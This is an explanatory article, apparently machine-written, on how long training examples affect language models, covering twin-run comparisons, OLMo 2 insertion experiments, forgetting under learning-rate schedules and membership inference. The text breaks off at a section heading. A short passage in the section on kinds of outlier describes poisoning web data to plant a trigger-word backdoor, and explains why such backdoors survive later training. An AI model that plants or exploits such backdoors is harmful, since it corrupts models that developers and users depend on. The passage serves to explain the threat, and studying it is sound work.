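# How long the effects of a few outlier training examples persist through continued training

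## What it means for a training example to have a lasting effect

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may train on trillions of words before its release. Most of that text resembles other text in the collection, but some does not, such as a page about a rarely mentioned person, a false statement, a deliberately planted document, or a long run of junk characters. An outlier example is a training example that differs from most of the data in its content, its label, its source, or the size of the adjustment it causes to the model. People have different reasons to care whether the effects of such an example last through later training. An author may want to know whether a model still carries a trace of one book, a developer whether further training will remove the effects of a planted document, and an engineer whether one bad batch of examples has spoiled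 an expensive training run.

### Training in small steps

A network's output depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) by which it multiplies and adds up its input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training measures the model's error with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is almost zero when that probability is close to 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0.

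The training software does this for a batch of examples at a time. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write one step as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, Bₜ for the batch at step t, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step goes. Most real training software also rescales the gradient before applying it, but the outline is the same.

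Any one document is a very small part of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main training stage of the 7-billion-parameter model covered 3.9 trillion tokens in batches of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, which took roughly 930,000 steps. A document that fills one sequence supplies about a thousandth of the data for one step. However, the gradient depends on the current weights, so a slightly different step early on also alters every later step, even if the later batches stay the same.

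Developers divide training into stages. Pretraining is by far the longest and uses mostly web text. In OLMo 2, the learning rate rises from zero over the first 2,000 steps and then falls slowly. Mid-training follows on a smaller, more carefully chosen data mixture, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero, which is called annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Five of the six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) keep the learning rate constant throughout pretraining and lower it only afterwards.

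Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The order of these stages varies. For example, the largest K2-Horizon model went through RL first and SFT last.

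An example's timing therefore affects both how far it moves the weights and how much later training can disturb that change. Early text moves the weights further because the learning rate is high, but a long stretch of other data follows it. Text from the last steps of annealing barely moves the weights, and little data comes afterwards. The dose, or the number of times the model trains on the example or variants of it, also matters.

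### Four kinds of outlier

The most benign outliers are correct texts that resemble little else in the training data. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) ran an experiment on single examples with a true passage about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in their corpus of 2.5 billion tokens. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) reserves the word "outlier" for samples from a different distribution, which are often errors, and calls rare but valid ones "atypical". The broader usage covers both, since in either case the model can learn little about the example from the rest of the data.

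False or mislabelled examples go against what the other data would lead a model to predict. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture labelled "chair". For language models, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, invented facts, including one about a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C. False text need not look odd, though. Speck and Shepard paired their passage on Nicol with one of the same length and style about a made-up Gizmo Harrington, and chose the wording so that the two changed the batch gradient by almost exactly the same amount.

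Text is poisoned if an attacker wrote or selected it to change a model, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose an attacker puts up web pages on which gibberish always follows a certain nonsense word, and a developer's crawler collects them. A model trained on these pages may produce gibberish whenever the word appears in a prompt and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and the nonsense word its trigger. Persistence is a particular worry with backdoors because, if ordinary text never contains the trigger, later training on clean data has little chance to correct the behaviour.

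A batch is numerically extreme when it produces an unusually large gradient, whatever its text means. A page that repeats the same few characters thousands of times can do this, and the training loss may then jump, which engineers call a loss spike. Walsh and colleagues filter out documents with long repeated sequences for this reason, but they caution that the same sequence may coincide with a spike in one data order and not after a reshuffle. Reading a batch is an unreliable way to tell whether it is extreme, because the gradient also depends on the model's weights at that moment. Developers commonly clip the gradient, shrinking it when it exceeds a set length, which limits how much an extreme batch can change the weights but does not alter the gradient's direction.

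These categories overlap. An attacker's page may be false and may also produce a large gradient.

### Weights, likelihoods and behaviour

A trace is any difference that training on an example makes to the later model. It can be in the weights, in the likelihoods the model assigns to text, or in its behaviour. The weights can differ without changing the likelihoods, and the likelihoods can differ without changing the behaviour.

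Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a network, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) treats such networks as equivalent and shows that rescaling weights or flipping their signs can also produce them. One training example isn't expected to cause an exact swap, but the case shows that two models can have very different weights and still give the same answers, so distance between weights is a poor guide to what a user would notice.

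Likelihoods are closer to how a model behaves in use, but they can change measurably without changing its output. Suppose training on a passage raises the probability of its next word, at some point in the text, from 2% to 6%. This triples the word's likelihood, a gain of about 1.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms of probability). If another word has a probability of 50%, a model that always picks the most likely word will still never write the one from the passage at that point. Membership inference, the attempt to judge from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data, relies on differences of this sort. "Memorization" can mean anything from a slightly raised likelihood to word-for-word reproduction, and the term is used inconsistently. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers use it as a synonym for learning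 or fitting.

Effects on behaviour, meaning what the model writes or does in use, can vary in degree. O'Neill and colleagues ask their models what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C, and also whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model could repeat the fact correctly in answer to the first question but fail to apply it to the second. A training example can also affect answers about things it doesn't mention. For instance, a false statement about one metal might change answers about other metals, an effect that Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence.

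Models with identical weights assign identical likelihoods to text, and models with identical likelihoods behave the same apart from chance in the sampling of words. A difference in behaviour therefore implies a difference in both likelihoods and weights, but these can differ even when no difference in behaviour is found. Which of these effects matters depends on the purpose. In a copyright or privacy dispute, a faint trace in the likelihoods may be the evidence someone wants, while a developer looking for a backdoor cares about behaviour, including on prompts that hardly anyone will type.

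### The run that never happened

If a model still does something long after training on an example that taught it, this does not establish that the example had a lasting effect, because other examples may teach the same thing. For instance, a model trained on a page explaining that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain may still give this explanation a hundred thousand steps later because thousands of other pages make the same point. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a data set of shapes from which someone removes two circles and a star. A model trained from scratch on the remaining shapes still classifies the missing circles correctly, since many circles remain, but gets the star wrong because it needed that example to classify it.

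Language models have other ways to produce text they never saw. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can give the answer to a sum it has never seen. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a model can also reproduce a text deleted from its training data if near-duplicates or shorter overlapping fragments remain.

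The way out is to define persistence as a difference from a counterfactual run, or twin: a training run identical to the real one except that the examples in question are absent. In the notation of Lesci and colleagues, the effect of training on a text x at step g, as it stands at a later step c, is

τ = Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)

Here Y_c is some measure of the model at step c, such as the log-likelihood of x, and ∞ means the model never trained on x. Lesci and colleagues call the difference instantaneous memorisation when c equals g, persistent memorisation at any later step, and residual memorisation at the end of training. The same comparison can measure effects on weights or behaviour if Y_c is a distance between weights or the rate of some behaviour. Retention is the share of the peak effect that remains after a stated amount of further training.

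Comparing a model with a twin trained without the example isolates the example's effect, which comparing the model with its own past would not do. Later training may improve predictions of nearly all text, including the example, so the example's likelihood can rise while its own contribution shrinks. The twin improves too, so subtracting its likelihood removes the general gain.

Random choices at the start of training and in the order of the data make any two runs diverge, so Speck and Shepard gave both twins the same random seed, kept them identical to the last bit up to the chosen step, and then changed one row in a batch of 256. Other text has to fill that row in the twin trained without the example, so any measured effect is relative to the replacement text. Related examples also complicate the comparison, because adding a set of physics papers may make every physics paper more likely,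 including papers outside the set. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) deal with this by pairing similar documents and tossing a coin to decide which of the two goes into training. They can then use the left-out document to measure how much the likelihood changes without direct exposure.

Some definitions use many runs instead of one pair. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares the average performance on an example of models trained with it and models trained without it. This measures the example's typical effect under a training procedure. Comparing one model with its matched twin measures the effect in that particular model, which is closer to what a developer with a single finished model wants to know.

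### Survival and renewal

An effect can last because the original change to the weights survives, more or less undisturbed by later steps. It can also last because later data renew it, rebuilding what would otherwise fade. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, offer a simple model that keeps the two apart. Let s be the strength with which a network holds some pattern and S its full strength. At every step a fraction d of the strength leaks away, and each time the pattern appears in the data, learning closes a fraction η of the remaining gap:

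sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)[sₜ + η xₜ(S − sₜ)]

where xₜ is 1 if the pattern appears at step t and 0 otherwise. Take d = 0.001 and η = 0.1, purely for illustration. A pattern that never comes back keeps less than 1% of its strength after 5,000 steps. A pattern that returns on average once in a hundred steps settles at about half of full strength and stays there for as long as training goes on. The model treats each pattern as a separate number with a constant leak, which real networks do not obey, but it makes the distinction easy to see.

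If the later appearances of the pattern come from ordinary data, the twin is trained on them too. The gap between the two runs then closes without either model forgetting the pattern, and what the models retain can no longer be attributed to the first example.

When an example helps produce the later training data, its lasting effect can be defined in two defensible ways. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a playful style favoured metaphors about goblins, and how training on the models' own outputs could then reinforce the habit. If a twin trains on those same outputs, the comparison isolates what survived in the weights, because both models receive the same reinforcement. If the twin generates its own later data, that data would contain fewer goblin metaphors, so the comparison would count the reinforcement as part of the effect.

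### Dilution or early influence

One intuition is that a few examples among billions get diluted, because each contributes only a small part of one training step, and hundreds of thousands of other steps follow that do nothing specific to preserve it. Lesci and colleagues acknowledge this view, writing that one may expect an individual instance "to have little impact on the final model".

The other intuition is based on the fact that each training step starts from the weights the previous steps produced. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a phase at the start of training in which a network learns patterns that are hard to overwrite. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, suggests that early structure becomes fixed because later learning comes to depend on it. On this view, a small change at the right moment could affect all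 the later learning that depends on it. However, the argument concerns long stretches of early data, such as a whole language, and *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) likewise varies the entire first half of training, so applying the argument to a single page is an extrapolation.

The intuitions may also be about different traces. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) describes memorization and forgetting as "two seemingly contradictory phenomena", but they are easier to reconcile if they occur in different places. A model could stop assigning extra likelihood to a passage while its weights remain permanently changed by it, or it could keep a habit after forgetting every sentence that taught it.

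## Documents seen once in the training of OLMo 2

To measure how long a single document affects a model's likelihoods, researchers need to compare a training run that includes the document with a matching run that doesn't. The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, along with its training data, the order of the data, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Banaei and colleagues, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, repeated the model's mid-training with several thousand documents of their own mixed in, and used the published run for comparison.

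### Matched pairs and a coin toss

Walsh and colleagues use mid-training largely to improve the model's mathematical ability. For the 1B model, this stage follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and takes 23,852 steps, during which the learning rate falls to zero. Each step uses 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 50 billion tokens. Banaei and colleagues started from the published weights and reconstructed the order of the official run's data. They trained their model on the same chunks in the same order, except where they replaced the original text with their own documents. The inserted text came to 67.3 million tokens, or 0.135% of the stage.

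In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) had already used an official OLMo 2 run as a control for ten experiments that shared one training run. The KTH researchers added a second control by pairing similar documents and training on one from each pair, chosen at random. The candidates were mostly papers from the preprint server arXiv, Wikipedia pages, and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The researchers grouped documents from the same source by length, sorted them by how well the model predicted them before mid-training, and paired neighbours, which gave 7,814 pairs.

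They then scored every document with both models. A document's gain is its average log-likelihood per token under their model minus the same average under the twin. The effect of training on a document is the average, over all pairs, of

gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner).

Comparing two models on the same text controls for the document's difficulty. Subtracting the partner's gain controls for any effect the insertions as a whole had on similar text. Since the inserted documents differ from their partners only by chance, a consistent difference in gain must come from training on the inserted documents.

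### The size of the effect

For their main result, Banaei and colleagues took 4,832 pairs of real documents that were new to the model and inserted one of each pair into training once. To make sure the documents were new, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of pretraining and mid-training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. At the end of mid-training, one exposure had raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229). The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

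Nats are based on natural logarithms, so a gain of x nats multiplies a probability by eˣ. A gain of 0.0221 nats per token therefore made each token of the document about 2.2% more probable on average. This would raise a word's probability from 10% to 10.2%, a change nobody would notice in the model's output. Over 1,000 tokens, the gains add up to 22.1 nats, which makes the whole document about four billion times as probable as before, though still far too improbable for the model to write by chance.

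The average effect differed little between sources, from about 0.018 nats per token for Wikipedia pages to 0.026 for the opening parts of arXiv papers. These documents were new to the model but otherwise fairly ordinary, so they are outliers only in a weak sense. The study also included 200 pairs of much stranger texts, made of random tokens, shuffled text or samples from a model. Their average effect was more than twice as large, at 0.0564, but their scores were unstable between runs, and the researchers left them out of the pooled results.

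Part of the effect depends on the exact form of the text. In another group, the model trained on versions of papers derived from their LaTeX source (the code used to typeset them). When the researchers scored the same papers as text extracted from PDFs, the effect was only about 35% as large, with a wide confidence interval of 10% to 53%.

### Forgetting hidden by the learning rate

One simple test for forgetting is whether the finished model shows a weaker effect for documents it trained on long ago. Banaei and colleagues found that, over the first 90% of the run, the final effect was nearly the same whenever the document had appeared, and if anything slightly larger for later ones. A document from update 2,000 was about as detectable as one from update 20,000. Taken alone, this suggests that the model forgets almost nothing over 45 billion tokens of further training.

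Checkpoints saved during the run show that this conclusion is wrong. The researchers scored all the documents with both models every 1,000 updates and aligned the results by when each document was inserted. Before insertion the effect was within 0.0011 nats of zero, as expected. It then jumped and began to fall, to 68% of its measured peak after a further 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. One update covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the effect had shrunk by more than half after some 10 billion tokens of other text. The twin trained on the same text in the meantime, which rules out the explanation that it had caught up.

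The finished model hides this decline because early documents start from a much higher peak. At update 2,000 the learning rate was still about 92% of its starting value, whereas at update 22,000 it was about 8%. For documents inserted before update 4,000, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of this survived to the end of the stage. For those inserted after update 20,000 the peak was only 0.0217, but 82% survived. The final effects are then

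0.0843 × 0.21 ≈ 0.018

0.0217 × 0.82 ≈ 0.018

A document seen early in training has a stronger effect at its peak than one seen late, but more of that effect fades because more training follows it. By the end of the run, the early document's effect has fallen by about four fifths and the late document's by less than a fifth, which leaves the two equally strong.

The effects fade more than these figures suggest. The first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after an insertion, so the true peak, immediately after the model trained on the document, was higher than the measured one. This may also help explain why the measured peaks differ by a factor of only four between the early and late groups while the learning rate differs by a factor of about ten, because the effect of an early document would fade more before the first checkpoint. The decline does seem to slow a great deal over time.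 Documents from the first 4,000 updates still had 21% of their peak effect after roughly 20,000 further updates, which is no lower than the 19% measured across documents after 12,000 to 16,000. The two figures cover different mixes of documents, but it makes sense that little more would fade once the learning rate is close to zero.

The cancellation is also less exact for documents inserted in the middle of the run. The earliest and latest documents both end at about 0.018, below the overall average of 0.022, so those in between must end higher, at around 0.024.

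### Other learning-rate schedules

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) found the same pattern without inserting anything. They measured a finished model's loss on each of its training batches, in their original order. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from shortly before the end of training and slightly higher on the very last ones. When the learning rate instead dropped to a hundredth of its value after 70% of training, the loss was lowest on batches from before the drop, because later batches had barely changed the weights.

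Their explanation starts from AdamW, the training algorithm that OLMo 2 also uses. AdamW shrinks the weights very slightly at every step, by an amount set by a constant λ called weight decay. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the coefficient

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and T is the last step. The first factor is larger for updates made at a high learning rate. The remaining factors give the share left after all the later shrinking, so early updates lose more.

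In the OLMo 2 run, however, the shrinking of earlier updates by weight decay accounts for little of the forgetting. With the settings that Banaei and colleagues list (a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that starts at about 0.000074), even the earliest update would keep about 91% of its size. Yet the effect of the early documents fell to 21% or less, so most of the loss must come from later updates moving the weights in other directions. Bergsma and colleagues account for this with a separate term, reasoning that an update becomes less useful for its own batch as the rest of the network changes.

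With a constant learning rate, nothing offsets the forgetting. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and compared its loss on earlier training text with its loss on new text. The model's advantage on the earlier text peaked about 0.15 billion tokens after training on it, and most of that advantage disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens after. The curve was the same whether they tested the model after 20 billion or 500 billion tokens of training. In OLMo 2, 39% of the effect remained after 8 to 13 billion tokens. OLMo 2's falling learning rate is one likely reason for the difference, and the tenfold gap in model size may be another.

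A different schedule can also favour late documents. Lesci and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models, at the end of the first pass through the data, when a third of training remained and the learning rate was still falling. They found that the most recent batches were the best remembered. The finding that early and late documents end up equal therefore may not apply to models trained with another schedule.

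### Repeated documents

To measure the effect of dose, Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times.

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Average rise in a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 8.4% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 107% |

The effect in nats is almost exactly proportional to the number of copies up to 32, and even a single copy has an effect. Spacing made little difference. Four copies packed into 1% of the run left an effect of 0.0757 nats, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread across the run.

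Another experiment, on larger models, also suggests that loss on a document falls linearly with the number of times it is seen. *How2Everything* (2026), a project that collects instructions for practical tasks from the web and tests how well models can write such instructions, reports a 10-billion-token mid-training run of Olmo 3 7B, a later model from the Allen Institute, with some source documents repeated up to ten times. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, was 10.4 for documents left out of training, 8.5 for those included once, 6.1 after three exposures, 3.0 after six and 1.4 after ten. Converted to nats, the reductions in loss are about 0.20, 0.53, 1.24 and 2.01, or roughly 0.2 per exposure throughout.

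A single exposure thus had about nine times the effect it had in OLMo 2 1B. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the larger model, the shorter training stage, or the comparison of different groups of documents instead of twins. The straight line cannot continue forever, because perplexity cannot fall below 1. In the 32-billion-parameter version, perplexity had fallen to 1.4 after six exposures and only to 1.2 after ten.

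### The effect of post-training

Banaei and colleagues next put both their model and its twin through the official OLMo 2 post-training, with the same data, order and seeds for each. After supervised fine-tuning, the average effect of a single exposure was 70% of its value at the end of mid-training. It rose to 90% after preference training and was 89% after reinforcement learning, at the step that corresponds to the released assistant. For an early document, the effect at the end of mid-training was already only about a fifth of its peak.

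Low learning rates in post-training probably help explain why so much of the effect survived. Compared with the rate at the start of mid-training, fine-tuning started at less than half, preference training started at about a thirtieth, and reinforcement learning used less than a hundredth. The recovery between fine-tuning and preference training is harder to interpret, because the preference data did not contain the documents and the model can't have relearned them from it. It seems more likely that fine-tuning compressed differences in likelihood generally and preference training widened them again. If so, the size of an effect in nats depends partly on how a model spreads its probabilities, and not only on what it has retained from a document.

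Although 89% of the average effect remained, the effects on individual documents changed considerably. The correlation between a pair's effect after mid-training and its later effect was 0.59 after fine-tuning, 0.34 after preference training, and 0.32 in the finished assistant. The effect after mid-training therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between pairs in the finished assistant. StackExchange posts, which had been the easiest documents to detect, became about as hard to detect as arXiv papers.

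### Identifying one document or a collection

Measurements like these can rarely prove that a company trained a model on a particular book if the book appeared only once in training. Banaei and colleagues scored each document by its gain over the twin and set a threshold at which the test wrongly flags 1% of held-out documents. At that threshold, the test correctly flags only 3.8% of inserted documents. Adjusting each score for the estimated noise in that document raises the figure to 8.8%.

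The variation among documents is larger than the effect. The difference within a pair averages 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. A randomly chosen inserted document therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen held-out one 76.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% when the two are matched partners.

A positive result is even less reliable when few of the tested documents were in the training data. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 documents, 20 of which were in the training data. At these error rates, the test flags about 100 documents that were not in the data and, on average, fewer than one that was.

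With a separate threshold for each source, the test catches 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. StackExchange posts are short and formulaic, and their gains differ less from one post to another. The detection rate for arXiv papers rises with the number of copies, from 14% with two to 41% with four and 79% with eight, although there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

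Training on a collection of documents is much easier to detect than training on a single document, because averaging removes most of the variation between documents but not the effect. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation from 0.0309 to about 0.0086, and the expected effect is more than 2.5 times that. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

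An investigator would not have the exact twin, but might have a similar model. The test needs 14 pairs if the comparison model is another official run of the same stage, which used the same data in a different order, and 87 if only the published weights from before mid-training are available. Methods that use no comparison model do little better than chance once the documents in each pair are equally difficult.

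Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about single documents using more compute. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on different subsets of a web data set to compare each document's likelihood across many models trained with and without it. Under typical training conditions, a document from the training data still outscored an excluded document less than 70% of the time. Changing the random seed could also change whether a given document was classified as training data.

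### Documents that neither model trained on

Held-out documents were more likely under the model with the insertions than under its twin, although neither model had trained on them. The difference was 0.0421 nats per token for arXiv papers, 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. For arXiv papers, this spillover is larger than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own inclusion in the training data. An inserted arXiv paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, and roughly two thirds of that did not come from its own inclusion.

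The other inserted documents are the most likely cause, since arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text and arXiv shows the largest shift. Banaei and colleagues cannot rule out that small technical differences between the runs, such as the number of processors and the software used for part of the calculation, also contributed. Random variation in the order of the data is not enough to explain the shift, because two official runs with different seeds differed by an average of only 0.0001 on text that neither had trained on.

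Without matched partners, spillover can lead to badly wrong conclusions. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which they had inserted, the test classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more documents doesn't help, because all the papers shift in the same direction.

The experiment is also limited in what it can establish about a single document, because all 7,814 insertions took place in one run and the twin lacks all of them rather than just one. Comparing within pairs removes the shared shift on average, but not exactly in every pair, and some of the variation between documents comes from the insertions affecting some papers more than others. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interference by briefly training a model on the data of one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of all the others. Their experiments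 had little in common and did not affect one another. But when they trained a model on the answers to one set of science questions, its accuracy on a harder set from the same benchmark rose by 6.2 percentage points. Insertions can evidently interfere when they resemble each other, as thousands of arXiv papers do.

### Larger models and actual output

All the figures for forgetting and post-training come from the mid-training and later stages of one small model. Several results suggest that larger models would show stronger effects. Lesci and colleagues found that memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger Pythia models, and Bordt and Pawelczyk found that most of their interventions had more effect as model size increased. But larger models usually train on more data too. Hayes and colleagues found that documents became easier to detect as models grew when the amount of data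 was fixed, but not when it increased in proportion to model size. In the latter case, their billion-parameter model was among those in which documents were hardest to detect.

A detectable gain in a document's likelihood is also a poor guide to what a model will write. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their test rated most likely to be training data for one model, of which 713 were. They then estimated how likely the model was to continue each of these 713 correctly from its first 50 tokens. Even for the easiest one, it would take about 230,000 sampled continuations to have a 90% chance of getting the original text. *How2Everything* reports a similar result for documents that a model saw repeatedly. Ten exposures brought Olmo 3 7B close to predicting the documents perfectly, but improved its scores at writing the procedures described in them only modestly, and not steadily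 with each further exposure.

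## Following one removed example through the rest of a training run

The OLMo 2 experiment measured how fast documents lose their effect, but it added thousands of documents together, and the measured curve does not explain why the effect shrinks. For a single example, we can use calculus to approximate what happens to the effect. We compare two runs that differ only in whether they include the example, and work out how each later training step changes the difference between them.

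### From one gradient to the final model

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, introduced this comparison to find training examples worth deleting. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain training rule given earlier, without the rescaling that most real software adds. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, remove the example from one step only and call the result its trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence on a test text:

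influence = ℓ(θ′_T, test) − ℓ(θ_T, test)

Here ℓ is the loss, θ_T the final weights of the actual run, and θ′_T the final weights of the run without the example. A positive value means the example helped. If the test text is the example itself, the value equals the memorisation τ of Lesci and colleagues, because the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The removed example's place in the batch stays empty here, whereas Speck and Shepard filled it with another text.

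Suppose the example appears at step s, and let g be the gradient of its loss. For simplicity, let the batch loss be the sum of the losses on its examples. The actual run subtracts ηₛg from the weights and the other run does not, so immediately after the step the two differ by

δₛ = ηₛ g

At the next step both runs train on the same batch, but from slightly different weights. If the batch had the same gradient at both points, the two runs would move in parallel and the gap would stay as it was. The gap changes only because the gradients differ. For a small gap, the difference between them is roughly Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Each later step therefore turns the gap into

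δₜ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Applying this at every step up to the last one, T, and comparing the result with the test text gives

influence ≈ q · (I − η_T H_T) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ηₛ g

where q is the gradient of the test loss at the final weights. Reading from the right, ηₛg is how far the example moved the weights, and the bracketed factors are what later training did to that displacement. The dot product with q then measures whether the remaining displacement matters for the test text. A displacement at right angles to q hardly changes the test loss, so a trace can remain in the weights without affecting the text chosen to look for it.

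### Steep and flat directions

Along a single direction in weight space, the curvature is a number, λ (unrelated to the weight-decay constant in the OLMo 2 discussion), and each step multiplies the gap between the two runs by 1 − ηλ. In a steep-sided valley, the run further up the side gets a stronger push towards the bottom, so the gap closes quickly. On nearly flat ground, there is almost no push, so the gap barely shrinks.

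In this calculation, a steep direction has ηλ = 0.001 and a flat one has ηλ = 0.00001, and both values stay constant. The last column of the table is for an example whose initial effect on the test loss comes 80% from the steep direction and 20% from the flat one.

| Further steps | Left in the steep direction | Left in the flat direction | Left of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 49% |
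| 5,000 | 0.7% | 95% | 20% |
| 20,000 | almost nothing | 82% | 16% |

The combined effect halves within 1,000 steps. By step 5,000, however, almost all of what remains is in the flat direction, and the next 15,000 steps remove only another four percentage points. The effect of the OLMo 2 documents also faded quickly at first and then more slowly, although the falling learning rate in that run would have slowed the decline even if the effect had been in a single direction.

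Annealing slows forgetting because every factor contains the learning rate. When ηλ is small, the share of the displacement left in a direction is about e raised to −λ times the sum of all later learning rates, so that sum matters more than the number of steps. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the 5,000 steps instead of staying constant, the sum is half as large, and the steep direction keeps 8% of its displacement instead of 0.7%. The final 500 steps contribute a hundredth of this sum. An example seen just before those steps would keep more than 97% of its effect in the steep direction, compared with 61% at a constant rate.

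The same multiplication can enlarge a disturbance. When ηλ is above 2, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, so the displacement changes sign and grows at every step. With ηλ = 2.1, it grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Where the curvature is negative, as on top of a ridge, two runs move apart at any learning rate. If ηλ is −0.001, the gap grows about 150-fold in 5,000 steps. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports one such direction in an image classifier, with a curvature of about −5.

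In real training, the flat and steep directions can also change between batches, because each batch has its own Hessian. A displacement that lies in a flat direction for one batch may lie in a steep one for the next.

### Later examples that make an earlier one redundant

Whether a direction is steep depends largely on the later data. For the loss used in language models, a common approximation builds the Hessian of a batch from its gradients alone, by multiplying each example's gradient with itself (as an outer product) and adding up the results. It assumes that the model's predicted probabilities change almost linearly with small changes in the weights. With this approximation, Wang and colleagues rewrite everything to the right of q in the formula, which they call the data value embedding of an example. For an example x seen at step s, it is

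E(x) = ηₛ gₓ − ηₛ Σ (g_z · gₓ) E(z)

where the sum runs over every example z in every later batch. The first term is the original change to the weights. Each later example then subtracts something, in proportion to the overlap between its gradient and that of x.

Their illustration is an early text about quantum computing. Removing it makes little difference to the final model if many similar texts follow, because the model learns much the same things from them, but the text keeps more of its influence if hardly any follow. Suppose a later example has exactly the same gradient as x and reduces the remaining effect of x by 1%. A hundred such examples leave 37% of the effect, while a hundred with gradients at right angles to that of x leave all of it.

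An example with exactly the opposite gradient also reduces the effect of x by 1%, because multiplying a gradient by itself removes its sign. In this approximation, a later correction therefore reduces the first example's effect as much as a later repetition does, even though the two leave the model with different predictions.

If an outlier has no similar successors, later examples subtract almost nothing and E(x) stays close to the original change. It therefore seems doubtful that rare examples simply get diluted, at least in their effect on the weights. But the similarity that matters is between gradients, and even a page about an unknown person shares grammar, punctuation and layout with millions of others. The part of its gradient that concerns these shared features would fade, while the part that concerns the person could last. The lasting part would be hard to notice, because only a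 test text whose gradient points in a similar direction would reveal it. In the OLMo 2 experiment, strange texts such as random tokens ended up with more than twice the usual effect. This fits the reasoning above, but those texts may also have had larger gradients to begin with.

### Early, middle and late batches in Pythia-410M

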